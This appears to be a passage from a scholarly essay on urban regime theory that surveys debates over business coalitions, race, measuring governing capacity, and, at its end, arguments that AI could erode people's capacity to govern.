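| Rotterdam safety coalition, from 2002 | No, its main members were parties, the mayor, police and prosecutors | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, depending on the length required |
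| Arnhem–Nijmegen housing, from 2005 | Yes, including builders | Yes, until the crisis | Yes, at first | No, support fell away after 2010 |
| Large Latin American metropolis, as Bassols Ricárdez describes it | Yes, in several overlapping groups | Difficult to arrange | No single agenda | Not established |

Only Atlanta clearly meets all four criteria, which is unsurprising because scholars derived them largely from its example. The other cases fall short in different ways, so labeling them only as non-regimes would omit most of what the researchers learned.

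### Pierre's case for urban governance

Jon Pierre (2014), in *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space?*, argues that the theory is tied to its time as well as its country because it draws on how governments and corporations typically behaved in the United States in the industrial era. He thinks this makes it insensitive to economic globalization, changes in the relations between levels of government, and new kinds of actors and issues. He prefers urban governance theory, in which researchers ask who controls the resources critical to governing and how far they can sustain collective action, without assuming who those people will be.

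American history partly supports Pierre. Smith notes that most large and medium-sized American cities followed a pattern like Atlanta's because urban renewal was a national program, so some of what looks like a general fact about cities may be an effect of one federal policy. Stone has partly accepted this point, since he and Whelan set out to put the regime concept in a more explicit historical context.

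Governance theory travels well largely because it assumes so little. In a passage that van Ostaaijen quotes, Mossberger concedes that regime analysis is undertheorized but says governance is even more so, "because it can be so many things". Nearly every city has governance, so the term does badly on Sartori's test. Pierre's question about who controls the critical resources is worth asking anywhere, but Stone's theory also makes a falsifiable prediction that a coalition without resources to match its agenda will not last.

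Other scholars have adapted the theory for use abroad. Lambelet traced exchanges of resources in Zurich and Bern and concluded that contrasting types of regime governed the two cities. Van Ostaaijen turns Stone's four components into questions about who supports an agenda, what resources they have and how they work together. He does not have to decide beforehand whether a city has a regime, and the questions worked for both the failure in Arnhem–Nijmegen and the success in Rotterdam.

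The British political scientist Jonathan Davies argued in 2003 that regime theory could not explain urban coalitions in the United Kingdom, but he later used it in *Between Realism and Revolt*. The book examines how seven cities were governed between the financial crisis of 2008–9 and the coronavirus pandemic: Athens, Baltimore, Barcelona, Greater Dandenong in Melbourne, Leicester, Montreal and Nantes. To find out how governments carried through spending cuts and where alternatives emerged, Davies combines regime theory with the ideas of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who asked how ruling groups win consent.

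Davies found some features that appeared unevenly across the seven cities, including "weak hegemony", which means roughly that leaders won little active consent, and a "retreat to dominance", in which they relied more on imposing decisions. Their opponents were often weak too, although some protests spread. This suggests that a theory of how coalitions win cooperation can be useful in cities where leaders get little of it. The findings don't show that European cities have regimes like Atlanta's.

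### How strict the definition should be

A strict definition may leave too few regimes to study. Bassols Ricárdez reports Domhoff's view that regimes are exceptional and that Atlanta is the outstanding case. Researchers can't learn what causes regimes in general from one clear case. Yet strictness has also helped to multiply the types of regime. Van Ostaaijen describes how researchers compare a city with Atlanta, find that it doesn't quite match, and propose a new subtype for it.

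Requiring business participation has a worse drawback, because it turns a finding into a definition. Suppose a city council, labor unions and housing associations rebuilt a port together over thirty years. Under Mossberger and Stoker's criteria this would not be a regime, so it could never count against the claim that regimes need business. Imbroscio and Stone disagreed about whether a city can be governed for decades without business partners, and evidence should settle that question. Stone's later definition is better on this point because it allows evidence to do so, provided that researchers still record whether business took part.

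The duration criterion is more worth keeping. Stone's most important observation about Atlanta was that the partners outlasted the mayors. If any coalition that governs for four years counts as a regime, every administration has its own regime, and nobody can observe one surviving an election. A reasonable minimum would be for the cooperation to continue after a different mayor or majority takes office. This is less arbitrary than a fixed number of years, and it would exclude Manchester's property owners without requiring other cities to match Atlanta's four decades.

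## Economic structure, race and the decline of stable coalitions

Stone dropped business from his definition of a regime so that researchers could test whether a city's regime needs it. Evidence from the United States mostly suggested that it does, since even Maynard Jackson ended up governing with downtown business. Jonathan Davies concluded from this record that coalitions might not explain very much.

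### Whether the economy does the explaining

Davies argued from a Marxist position in 2002 that if business is almost always the indispensable partner, the explanation lies in economic structure. Private owners decide where to invest, and every mayor needs investment. On this view, the bargaining Stone described affects who gets which contract, but the economy largely determines the coalition's purpose. The argument also casts doubt on Stone's hope of bringing poorer residents into governing coalitions, because better political leadership would not change who controls investment.

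Jason Hackworth, a geographer, reached a related conclusion by studying how cities borrow. According to Stone and Whelan's summary of his 2007 book, institutions that control access to credit push cities to adopt market-friendly policies, although they have no formal role in city government. Hackworth sees competition for investment as a political project that powerful interests pursue and that residents can resist, though seldom for long, whereas Peterson had treated it as an impersonal force. Hackworth accuses regime theorists of an "extra-economic bias".

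Stone's position lies between economic determinism and pluralism. Dahl had treated politics as largely independent of the economy, and he conceded in an interview years later that he should have paid more attention to how markets limit officials. Stone accepts those limits, but he doesn't think they settle what a city will do. The political scientist Martin Shefter pointed out that city politicians have to win elections, promote the local economy, protect the city's credit and contain conflicts between groups. These needs often clash, and economic conditions don't determine how a mayor reconciles them, so someone still has to work out a way to combine them and find partners to carry it out.

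A 1968 study of school desegregation by the sociologist Robert Crain gives Stone some support. In Atlanta and Baltimore, civic elites involved themselves in school politics and desegregation went peacefully. In Boston and New Orleans they stayed out, activists exploited racial hostility, and desegregation turned violent. All four cities had capitalist economies, so capitalism alone can't explain the difference. But business executives were prominent in Atlanta's civic elite, so the comparison suggests only that it matters how such people use their position, and doesn't show that a city can manage without them.

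Davies and Stone are partly answering different questions. A condition that all American cities share can explain why business is so often part of their governing coalitions, but not why Atlanta's voters rejected a rail plan in 1968 and approved one in 1971, or why Chicago's development partnership concentrated on downtown and Milwaukee's on manufacturing. Dowding reads Stone as explaining how politicians acquire a capacity to act within structures of power, which leaves room for both kinds of explanation. Davies is more convincing on poverty, since Stone could find hardly any coalition that had made poverty its main priority. The best evidence against Davies would be a city that governed for decades with the kind of alternative economic partners Imbroscio proposed.

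### Whether political economy makes race secondary

Race is central to Stone's history of Atlanta, but Black leaders appear in it mainly as people who controlled votes that the executives needed. In *Analyzing Urban Politics*, McGovern describes a challenge from some scholars, who argue that structural racism fundamentally shapes power in cities and that theories like Stone's, which start from the division between public office and private wealth, treat race as secondary. The challenge gained momentum from research on the "carceral state", the system of policing, courts and prisons, and on the damage it has done in Black and Latino neighborhoods.

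This research matters to coalition theory because it may explain why some people have so little to offer a coalition. Stone attributes the exclusion of poor residents largely to their lack of resources. If aggressive policing makes people in a neighborhood less willing to vote, join organizations or deal with city hall, then the government has helped destroy the resources they would later need to enter a coalition. A researcher who starts with an existing coalition would miss this.

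By 2009, Stone and Whelan had accepted part of the criticism. They treated race and the professional outlook of those who run city agencies as causes distinct from capitalism. Hackworth had written that austerity after New York's 1975 debt crisis broke up the city's New Deal coalition. Stone and Whelan replied that racial conflict had done much to break it up, as had struggles since the 1960s over how agencies treated the people they served.

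They also drew on the sociologist Mary Pattillo, who studied redevelopment in a Chicago neighborhood. Residents there had reason to distrust officials' promises, because officials had retracted or denied earlier ones. Pattillo was particularly interested in the brokers who deal with elites on behalf of poorer residents. Atlanta's Black leaders fit her description fairly well, because they made bargains on behalf of tenants who had little say in them. A theory that counts "Black voters" as one partner can easily hide how little say those tenants had.

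McGovern accepts the research on the carceral state but warns against giving up political economy. He treats race and the market as the main forces structuring city politics, and divides this politics into two stages. In the mobilization stage, groups acquire resources, organization and a shared sense of what they oppose, and some learn to cooperate across racial and class lines. Policing and imprisonment can instead demobilize these groups. In the governance stage, which regime theorists have mostly studied, a winning electoral coalition tries to become a governing coalition.

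McGovern uses Philadelphia as his example. Downtown business elites had disproportionate influence there in the late twentieth century, and racial barriers kept Black residents from gaining much power despite their numbers. By the early 2000s, the city had lost many local corporations, young graduates were moving in and joining progressive causes, and years of punitive policing had provoked many Black and Latino residents to organize. Police pressure seems to have mobilized people in this case, though the carceral research more often finds the opposite. McGovern's framework allows for both outcomes but does not make clear when to expect each.

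Jim Kenney, a long-serving city councilman, easily won the 2015 mayoral race with a campaign built on these groups. He already had support in Irish and Italian South Philadelphia and from the building trades unions. He added LGBTQ voters, immigrants whom he defended against deportation, and supporters of criminal justice reform, for whom he had introduced a bill to decriminalize possession of small amounts of marijuana.

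Within weeks of taking office, Kenney gave a major speech to the chamber of commerce and praised some of its positions, much as Stone would expect. But the main item on his agenda was a tax on sugary drinks to pay for pre-kindergarten classes, repairs to parks and libraries in neglected neighborhoods, and schools that would also offer social services. The city council passed the tax in 2016, at half the rate he had asked for.

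Kenney was much more cautious about housing. Activists wanted a law requiring developers to include affordable homes, and a fee on new development to support the city's housing fund. The building trades and downtown business thought these measures would hurt the economy, and Kenney declined to take a stand. The activists kept pressing the council, and when it passed the fee, Kenney agreed to a sizeable increase in affordable housing funds. Civil rights groups also got him to press the building trades for commitments on minority hiring.

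McGovern takes this as evidence that mobilized groups can shape an agenda against the wishes of business. They clearly did, but what they won also fits Stone's rule about resources. The city could tax drinks and pay teachers without asking anyone to invest. It could not get affordable homes into private buildings unless developers still wanted to build, and there Kenney hesitated. The groups that won concessions needed enough organization before the election to be worth recruiting. A study that began with the new mayor's first meetings would not explain this, so McGovern's first stage adds something that regime theory lacked.

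### The loss of hometown executives

Much of McGovern's argument depends on the claim that organized business has become weaker. In *Corporate Citizenship and Urban Problem Solving*, Hanson, Wolman and colleagues (2006) examined this claim in 19 metropolitan areas known to have had an influential organization of chief executives. They traced changes in each area's economy, interviewed the director or a senior staff member at 17 of the organizations, and received completed questionnaires from the other two.

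These organizations had been able to act fast. One executive recalled a generation of about twelve company heads who were seldom away from the city, could meet at a day's notice, and could each promise a million dollars to a project. By the 2000s he was traveling half the time, and he didn't feel free to risk shareholders' money on a civic project that would probably fail. Another business leader thought the number of active executives in his city had fallen from about 50 to 17 in twenty years.

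Bankers had mattered most among local business leaders. Until the 1980s, most large cities had at least one major regional bank headquartered there. Its head often came from a local family, led the business organization and raised money from other executives. Deregulation and the property crash of the late 1980s led to a wave of takeovers. The new branch managers wanted promotion to a bigger market, and some moved away just as they were becoming useful. In 12 of the 19 areas, the business organization reported that some members had less authority to make decisions after their firms became regional offices.

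The number of headquarters explains only part of this. Between 1980 and 2003, the number of *Fortune* 500 companies fell from 16 to 7 in Pittsburgh and from 13 to 7 in Cleveland. But ten of the areas gained companies, partly because *Fortune* began including retail and service firms in 1995. Atlanta went from 4 to 12, so it had plenty of large companies whose executives could have taken part. The bank SunTrust kept its headquarters in the city but left its seat on the board of Central Atlanta Progress to its regional executive.

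The organizations adapted by hiring professional staff, who increasingly drew up the agenda, and by admitting the heads of universities, hospitals and foundations. Some merged with chambers of commerce. Philadelphia's organization of chief executives merged with the chamber in 2003, and the head of the chamber described the executives' new role as "high-impact cameos". Most organizations also shifted their focus from the central city to the wider region, which weakened their alliances with mayors.

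Universities and hospitals are in some ways better partners than the banks were. They are the largest employers in many areas, and most of them can't leave. But their presidents have less freedom to commit money and often hope to benefit from civic projects rather than pay for them. Foundations have money and work on civic problems every day, though most prefer education, health and social programs to economic development. But in northeastern Ohio, 70 foundations pooled resources in a $30 million fund for the regional economy in 2004. According to Strom's *Rethinking the Politics of Downtown Development*, nonprofit and real estate leaders came to dominate downtown business organizations as corporations, banks and department stores moved out.

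The evidence of decline is good but probably overstates the decline. Hanson and colleagues chose areas where executives had once been unusually influential, so there was more room for their influence to fall than to rise. Much of the testimony also comes from people remembering better days, and Hanson and colleagues suspect that the power of earlier executives is partly a myth. Their study is now twenty years old and can't show what technology companies or large property investors have done since.

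A company that has stopped sending its chief executive to meetings may still influence a city by threatening to leave. It has become a worse partner, but the city may need its investment as much as before. Such cases distinguish Davies's argument from Stone's more clearly than Atlanta in the 1960s could. If cities pursue the same policies without a business coalition, the economy probably shaped those policies more than the coalition did, whereas a change in priorities when the coalition weakens would show that it had influenced them.

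### Stone's change of mind

By 2009, Stone and Whelan were describing the alliance between city hall and downtown business as the product of a particular period after the Second World War, when the car and the suburbs threatened downtown. They saw signs that the alliance was fading, and Stone no longer presented it as the usual way to govern an American city. The two also admitted that regime theorists had concentrated on agreements among leaders and largely left out how ordinary residents coped with the results.

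They took the idea of "intercurrence", the coexistence of several political orders that began at different times and often conflict, from the political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek. In New Haven, for example, Mayor Lee put redevelopment in an agency that answered to him, and federal and foundation grants paid for most of its work, so the board of aldermen had little say. But he could not get a new charter approved, and the older system continued to limit him in most other matters. A researcher who looked only at redevelopment would have greatly overestimated his power.

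In *Reflections on Regime Politics*, Stone (2015) saw little reason to expect a stable and cohesive coalition with a high-priority agenda in today's cities. He kept the rule that resources must match goals, but proposed studying a broader "urban political order" with several tiers. This shift is a large concession, because it makes the regime of his Atlanta book one historical form of governing among others. It also makes his theory harder to test. Researchers can check whether a coalition of named partners has lasted, but it is less obvious what would count against the existence of a political order.

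Rich's department store had once led the campaign for rapid rail in Atlanta, but by 2015, Stone observed, Georgia State University was the main force in development around the old business center. The Braves baseball team was about to move to Cobb County, which had always refused a rail connection, and the business elite had apparently not tried to stop it. Stone found that the top leadership of American cities was fragmented. Some leaders cared about education and others about attracting affluent professionals, while many powerful businessmen simply looked for profitable deals with public subsidies. But he thought cities with healthy economies might have more freedom than before, because no tightly organized growth coalition was directing them.

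Stone, Stoker and colleagues (2015), in *Urban Neighborhoods in a New Era*, looked for signs of this freedom in Baltimore, Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Toronto. They found foundations, universities, unions and community groups taking part in decisions that mayors and executives had once made by themselves. In East Baltimore, the Annie E. Casey Foundation joined a redevelopment project and insisted on better terms for people who had to move. Compensation rose from a house's market value to its replacement cost. In Los Angeles, residents near the LA Live entertainment complex negotiated a community benefits agreement, in which a developer makes commitments to local people in return for their support. Most of those who benefited were immigrants, many of them noncitizens who could not vote.

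The political scientist Timothy Weaver doubted that this was a new era, and debated the point with the book's editors in *Forum Dialogue* (Stone, Stoker and Weaver 2018). He argued that downtowns still got most of the investment and that the market still led redevelopment. More than a quarter of Philadelphia's residents were poor in 2016 despite the revival of its center. He described residents who bargained over compensation as "negotiating the terms of surrender". He thought gentrification might have displaced more people in some cities than urban renewal had, though he acknowledged that nobody had shown this systematically.

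Stone and Stoker, who had themselves described neighborhood improvement as a glass only a quarter full, replied that small changes can accumulate and that the fair comparison was with the years when cities cleared neighborhoods. They are right on that comparison, since a family that can afford another house is better off than one that can't. But in most of their examples, residents get better terms for somebody else's project. The neighbors of LA Live could make their support valuable to a developer who needed the city's help, but they had not gained the means to build what they would have chosen. Weaver's doubts are therefore most convincing about who sets the agenda.

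Jones-Correa and Wong (2015), in *Whose Politics?*, argue that Stone still relied too heavily on elites, and give examples of neighborhood organizations, nonprofits, labor movements and immigrant groups that had sustained alternative agendas. McGovern (2025), in *Mobilization Politics*, makes the strongest recent case for this view. He returns to Philadelphia and argues that an upsurge of activism over policing, insecure work, affordable housing and workforce diversity is transforming how the city makes policy. He connects the upsurge with immigration, gentrification and an economy based on innovation, conditions that many other cities share. Philadelphia may still be unusual in how strong its unions are and in having had a mayor so willing to work with activists.

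A dispute over a downtown basketball arena shows how hard it can be to tell who governs Philadelphia now. Mayor Cherelle Parker, who succeeded Kenney in 2024, and the building trades supported the arena, while residents of neighboring Chinatown organized against it for more than two years. The council approved it in December 2024. A few weeks later the owners of the 76ers abandoned the plan and agreed with Comcast, which owned the team's existing arena, to stay in South Philadelphia. Chinatown's residents got the outcome they wanted despite losing the vote, and their campaign may have helped by delaying the project. But two businesses made the final decision privately, and Parker, who had spent months winning approval for the arena, could not hold the team's owners to the plan.

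## How to measure governing capacity apart from victories

A researcher who judged power by who wins open conflicts would have recorded the council's vote for the Philadelphia arena as a victory for Mayor Parker, and might have stopped following the case before the team's owners changed their minds.

A visible dispute is an open conflict, such as a vote, lawsuit or veto, with identifiable sides and a recordable outcome. A coalition's dispute record is the share of visible disputes it wins. Its governing capacity is the range of agendas it can carry out, and the two can differ greatly. For example, Atlanta's executives lost two important votes in the late 1960s but still got their rail system.

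### What a dispute record leaves out

People seldom start a fight over something they have no means of achieving. If tenants want a clinic but know nobody who would pay for it, they will probably never propose one, so nobody will have to defeat them. A coalition that gives up its harder goals may even win a larger share of its contests, because only the easy ones remain. Some groups are also more likely than others to be missing from the record of contests. Newman and colleagues (2012), who studied organizations that advocate for urban youth, point out that minors can't vote and that only a fraction of adults in the largest American cities have children in the public schools.

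A record of disputes also counts a veto and an accomplishment as one win each. Voters in Kalamazoo stopped a redevelopment program with a single referendum, while Atlanta's rail system required a tax, engineers and years of cooperation. Blocking a project can matter enormously to the people in its path, so any account of power should include it. But researchers should record vetoes separately from accomplishments, because a group that can block a project may be unable to carry one out.

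A record of wins also depends on who chose the issues, as Bachrach and Baratz warned. Someone who counted wins on the issues that Atlanta's leading figures named to Hunter would learn little about the schools and housing that Black leaders cared about.

Researchers choose issues as well. In all eleven cities that Marschall and Shah studied, the most frequently cited problems were social ones, including crime, drugs and poor health. Marschall and Shah left these out when they compared interviews with newspapers, because the causes lay largely outside school policy. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a list of school disputes drawn up the same way would omit the problems people mentioned most. They also had 123 newspaper articles from Boston and only 33 from Baltimore. If a researcher collected disputes from newspapers, a thinly covered city would seem to have few of them.

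### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose that every agenda requires some amount of authority, money, expertise and participation (residents' active involvement), and that a researcher can score each of these from zero upward. A coalition can carry out an agenda only if it has at least as much of each resource as the agenda needs, or *r*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ for each of the four, where *r*ᵢ is the amount the coalition has and *d*ᵢ is the amount the agenda needs.

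A coalition starts with 1 in authority, 3 in money, 3 in expertise and 2 in participation. Then a bank and a university leave, and money and expertise each fall to 1, while authority and participation stay the same.

| Agenda | Needs | Before the partners leave | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain routine services | (1, 1, 1, 0) | Can do | Can do |
| Build a convention center | (1, 3, 2, 0) | Can do | Lacks money and expertise |
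| Repair rental housing | (1, 2, 3, 1) | Can do | Lacks money and expertise |
| Reform the schools | (1, 3, 3, 2) | Can do | Lacks money and expertise |
| Expand job training and hiring | (1, 4, 3, 3) | Lacks money and participation | Lacks money, expertise and participation |

The coalition could carry out four of the five agendas before the partners left and can carry out only one afterward, but its authority is still 1. Suppose it faces ten disputes a year over permits, ordinances and appointments, all of which the council can settle by itself. The coalition can win eight of the ten in both years. Its dispute record stays at 80 per cent even though it can no longer carry out three of the four agendas it could before.

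Either departure alone would have reduced the coalition's capacity by the same amount. Without the bank the coalition would have had (1, 1, 3, 2), and without the university (1, 3, 1, 2), and in both cases it could only have maintained routine services. Persuading just one of them to return would therefore not restore any of the lost capacity, so a researcher can't divide the loss between the two partners. If both had stayed and the residents had withdrawn completely, leaving (1, 3, 3, 0), the coalition could still have provided services or built the convention center.

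"Four agendas" means that the coalition could pursue any one of the four, though it might not have enough money for two at once. The count greatly simplifies real cities. It gives school reform the same weight as routine services, and it assumes that money can never replace expertise, although a city can sometimes hire consultants.

A larger problem is that the model's four scores leave out trust, coordination and commitment. A bank, a university and a parents' group could have all the resources that school reform requires and still fail because the parents don't believe the bank's promises, or because nobody can get the three to act in the right order. Stone considers technical competence less important than the ability to get private actors to cooperate. According to Wang, Stone had also come to think by 2005 that emotional commitment and a sense of purpose did more than material rewards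 to keep people from leaving the work to others.

Legitimacy is missing too. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) notes that people on the edge of an advocacy coalition, such as think tank researchers, can contribute legitimacy as well as knowledge. Some resources also develop only through cooperation. Wang describes how Atlanta's planners and city officials accumulated knowledge by solving problems together for years. If the coalition had broken up, they would have kept their professional qualifications, but much of what they knew about working together would have lost its use.

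### Signs of capacity to look for

One measure is the share of its announced agendas that a coalition has completed. Adopting a policy shouldn't count as completing it. In 2000 Oakland, California, adopted a policy for creating small, autonomous schools. Oakland Community Organizations, a coalition of community organizers, had worked for it with a school reform group, the Bay Area Coalition for Equitable Schools. According to Education Week (2012), the policy led to 25 new small schools in its first four years. These schools are evidence that the campaigners and their partners could carry out the policy, not just win its adoption.

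Newman and colleagues followed this victory, and another by a San Francisco group, through to implementation. One of the researchers told Education Week that this stage is difficult for advocates because the policy may turn out differently from what they intended, at a time when they have to move staff and money to other projects.

A ratio of completed to announced agendas can mislead in much the same way as a dispute record. In the invented example, a prudent coalition would announce four agendas before its partners left and one afterward, and could complete all of them, leaving the ratio unchanged. Researchers should therefore also report the number and difficulty of agendas, and list the goals that residents asked for but the coalition never adopted.

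The resources that partners contribute are more informative than those they own or promise. A researcher can record money paid, staff lent, land transferred and time spent by people who have the authority to make decisions. Ownership is a poor substitute because a city can gain corporate headquarters, as Atlanta did, without gaining executives who take part. By contrast, when foundations stopped funding Pittsburgh's schools, anyone could see the change without waiting for a vote. This indicator works less well for a minister's endorsement or a union's patience, which have no price.

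Another measure is whether cooperation survives an election or a leader's exit. Oakland is a hard test because the state took over its school district and replaced the superintendent in 2003, three years after the small schools policy began. A researcher could compare how many schools opened before and after the takeover, and check whether the same groups were still working on them.

In an opinion piece, the political scientist Reckhow (2012) argued that school reformers who rely on insiders lose the chance to build a diverse coalition, and that voters often punish leaders who ignore this. She expected reforms funded by foundations to last longer if they could "prosper with lively democratic politics". Researchers could test her argument by comparing narrow and broad coalitions after an election. But a coalition's survival alone is weak evidence of capacity, since partners may stay together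 because nobody asks much of them.

Finally, a researcher can ask what stops if a partner leaves. The best evidence is an actual departure or refusal, such as Black leaders' opposition to Atlanta's first rail plan. The next best is evidence of what the partner supplies and whether anyone else could supply it. As the invented example shows, a researcher can't simply add up the losses from several departures.

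A city may well score high on some of these indicators and low on others. Marschall and Shah found that agreement on solutions was, if anything, lower in cities that scored higher on their other three measures of civic capacity, although the pattern could be chance. Stone cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's point that a government's capacity varies across policy areas. Reporting the indicators separately for each agenda therefore seems better than combining them into one score for a city.

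### Comparing cities by their circumstances

In *Explaining U.S. Urban Regimes* (2004), the political scientist Whitt Kilburn tried to explain why some American cities had progressive regimes while others had developmental or caretaker ones. A caretaker regime is roughly what Stone called a maintenance regime. Kilburn used published case studies of 14 cities and applied qualitative comparative analysis, which suits studies with too many cases for a narrative comparison but too few for most statistics.

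In the simplest version of this method, a researcher records which of several conditions each case has and whether the outcome occurred. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. The researcher then looks for combinations of conditions that the cases with the outcome share and the others lack.

Kilburn tested two market conditions (the city's fiscal resources and the mobility of local capital) and two democratic ones (civic participation and the election of representatives by ward). None of the four was necessary or sufficient for a progressive regime to emerge. Three combinations of market and democratic conditions accounted for the cities that had such a regime.

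This supports the idea that resources matter in combination and suggests there is more than one way to become a progressive city. In that respect it counts against the invented example, in which every agenda has one fixed list of requirements. For instance, a city with a weak tax base might manage if its employers can't easily leave, while a city with employers that can move easily might need more of other resources.

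The result is less secure than it may sound, because 14 cities can't cover all 16 possible combinations of four conditions that can each be present or absent. With so few cases, moving one city to a different category could change which combinations seem to matter. Kilburn also relied on other scholars to classify each city's regime, and they may have used different standards. Wang objects that this study and similar ones produce "at best simple descriptions of correlations" and don't explain how a regime forms. Wang is right that a combination of conditions doesn't show who brought the partners together, though the objection is a little dismissive of a method designed to find combinations.

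The main limitation for measuring capacity is that Kilburn explained what type of regime a city had, not how much its coalition could accomplish. Civic participation is a condition of the whole city, and a coalition may not be able to draw on it. Still, researchers can measure a city's circumstances without knowing which disputes the coalition won.

de Socio (2007), in *Business community structures and urban regimes*, took a similar approach to business resources. The study compared the kinds of corporations in 24 cities and found three typical patterns, which served as prototypes of three broad types of regime. How closely each city resembled a prototype generally matched the type of regime that earlier case studies had found there. De Socio suggests that the mix of companies may incline local business leaders towards some policies over others. This is useful for identifying potential partners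 before anyone has formed a coalition, although it can't show which executives will take part. A match may also arise partly because the authors of the case studies knew which companies dominated each city when they classified its regime.

### Oakland's reform coalition as a network

City-wide conditions can't show whether the members of a coalition work together. Ansell, Reckhow and Kelly (2009), in *How to Reform a Reform Coalition*, studied Oakland's school reform coalition as a network, with groups as points and the relationships between them as lines. To examine how such a coalition could change, they focused on outreach, which brings in more groups; agenda expansion, which gives them more reasons to join; and brokerage, in which a broker connects groups that have little direct contact.

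The network approach can show a loss that a list of members would miss. Suppose a coalition has ten groups, five based in neighborhoods and five in business and government. Within each set, every group works with every other, which makes 20 relationships. Only one other relationship, between a minister and a banker, connects the two sets. The coalition therefore has 21 of the 45 possible relationships, a network density of about 47 per cent. If the minister and the banker stop speaking, the density only falls to about 44 per cent, but the coalition splits into two halves that may no longer be able to combine residents' participation with money.

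Brokerage is therefore particularly relevant to the question of what stops when somebody leaves. The organizers in Oakland could mobilize residents, but they also needed people who knew how to design schools and deal with the district. A network map can show whether that connection depends on one person or several, but researchers also need a record of what the partners contribute to tell whether they have enough money to open a school. Relationships also change, so a map from one year may be of little use in judging whether a coalition can survive the next election.

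An earlier evaluation of Oakland's organizers, Research for Action's *Strong Neighborhoods, Strong Schools*, measured community capacity separately from school improvement. The indicators of capacity were leadership development, community power and social capital. Those for school improvement included curriculum and instruction, and school climate. The researchers interviewed parents, teachers, administrators, elected officials and reform groups, and observed events.

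Their separate indicators would let a researcher see that organizers had grown stronger before schools improved, or that schools had improved for other reasons. But the report's stated purpose was to show what community organizing had accomplished. A study with that purpose is likely to give less attention to goals that organizers abandoned, which a record of disputes also omits.

### Recording resources before the outcome

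To avoid circularity, a researcher has to assess a coalition's resources before the outcome is known. This is easiest when everyone knows in advance that a decision is coming. The law that gave New York's mayor control of the city's schools was due to expire in June 2009. *Bringing a Public Voice to the School Governance Debate* describes how a funder paid the Alliance for Quality Education in late 2007 to plan with three other organizations. The groups involved operated in all five boroughs, some working only on education and others on several causes.

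A researcher could have visited them at that point, about a year and a half before the deadline, and recorded their staff, budgets, members and contacts in the legislature. The researcher could then have written down what each proposed change required and predicted which ones the campaign could achieve. Experience in other cities can help identify those requirements. For example, a district planning small schools can find out what they cost elsewhere. It also helps if one person scores the resources and another, who hasn't seen those scores, later judges the results.

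Researchers should also compare such predictions with those of a simpler rule, such as expecting whoever won the most disputes last year to achieve the most this year. If the simpler rule predicts as well, measuring resources has added nothing. The two methods would make different predictions about the invented coalition, because its dispute record gives no reason to expect the convention center to fail. Researchers would have to include projects that were dropped early, or the sample would consist mostly of projects that had looked feasible.

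### Telling incapacity from unwillingness

A mayor who doesn't build a clinic may be unable to build it or may not want it. Inaction can be a choice, as in wealthy suburbs with modest public programs, and a city that maintains only routine services could have unused capacity. Measuring capacity by completed agendas would underestimate what such places can do.

How people respond when the means become available can help distinguish incapacity from unwillingness. If a foundation offers to pay for a delayed clinic and the mayor declines, a lack of money probably did not cause the delay. If the mayor had already applied for grants, drafted plans and looked for a site, incapacity is more likely. Mayor Kenney's caution about affordable housing in Philadelphia seems to reflect both. The extra funds he eventually accepted suggest that the city could have done more earlier, but he also had reason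 to worry about losing developers.

Whether a failure to act reflects unwillingness or incapacity also depends on which partner is being studied. The executives were unwilling to help with Maynard Jackson's plans for Atlanta's neighborhoods, and without their help he could not carry out the plans. Researchers should therefore ask separately what each partner wanted and what the coalition could do without those who refused.

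If Stone is right that people's goals depend partly on what looks achievable, it is harder to tell whether a coalition is unwilling to act or unable to. Suppose that before the bank and the university left, the hypothetical coalition wanted to reform the schools. Two years later, its remaining members may sincerely say that schools are not a priority. A researcher who first interviewed them then would conclude that they were unwilling, and miss that they had lost interest after losing the means to carry out reform.

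Repeated interviews can reveal this if they begin before the partners leave. A researcher should ask members which goals they would pursue with the resources they have, and then which they would pursue if money and expertise were available. If they still name the schools in the second answer, the loss of capacity explains their inaction fairly well. If they no longer do, the order of events matters, since a goal that faded only after the partners left may return when new partners arrive.

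## The argument that people could win disputes with AI systems and lose governing capacity

A coalition loses capacity when a bank or a university stops taking part. Residents could also lose capacity if these institutions all stayed but no longer needed anything residents can offer. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think machines could have roughly this effect on whole countries. If they are right, and Stone is right about how coalitions form, people could keep winning open conflicts over AI systems while becoming less able to carry out their own goals.

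A dispute with an AI system is usually a dispute with the people who own or use it. Visible disputes of this kind would include a patient's appeal after an insurer's software rejects a claim, or a town's vote on whether its police can use facial recognition.

### The five premises

1. Governments, companies and other institutions heed ordinary people partly because they need people's labor, knowledge, taxes and compliance.
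2. AI systems can replace many of these contributions.
3. Governing coalitions form around those who contribute what an agenda requires, so people whose contributions nobody needs have less say in what a coalition does.
4. People may keep their votes, courts and vetoes after others stop needing their contributions.
5. People could therefore keep prevailing in open conflicts and still be unable to assemble what their own goals require.

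The first two premises come from writers on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for both, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar case about incentives. The third premise is Stone's. The fourth comes partly from Kulveit and colleagues, who expect that democratic procedures might survive but mean less.

The fifth step extends urban theory to AI. Kulveit and colleagues similarly conclude that people could become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", but they don't contrast this with a record of who wins open conflicts.

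### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep economies and governments roughly in line with what they want. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other arises because institutions can't work without people. A government needs millions of them to staff its offices, pay taxes and serve in its army, and most have to comply without force. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence did much to make states more responsive to their citizens. They suspect it matters even more than elections.

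AI could make governments less dependent on people. A government could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, and use automated surveillance and weapons in place of police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI might eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. This is a forecast, and the figures they cite don't yet show it happening, since labor's share of national income in the United States had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

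*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. If AI removes the first reason, a government gains less by investing in its citizens. Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Boston's Mayor Menino connected good schools with the city's future, but a mayor who expected machines to do most of the work might not.

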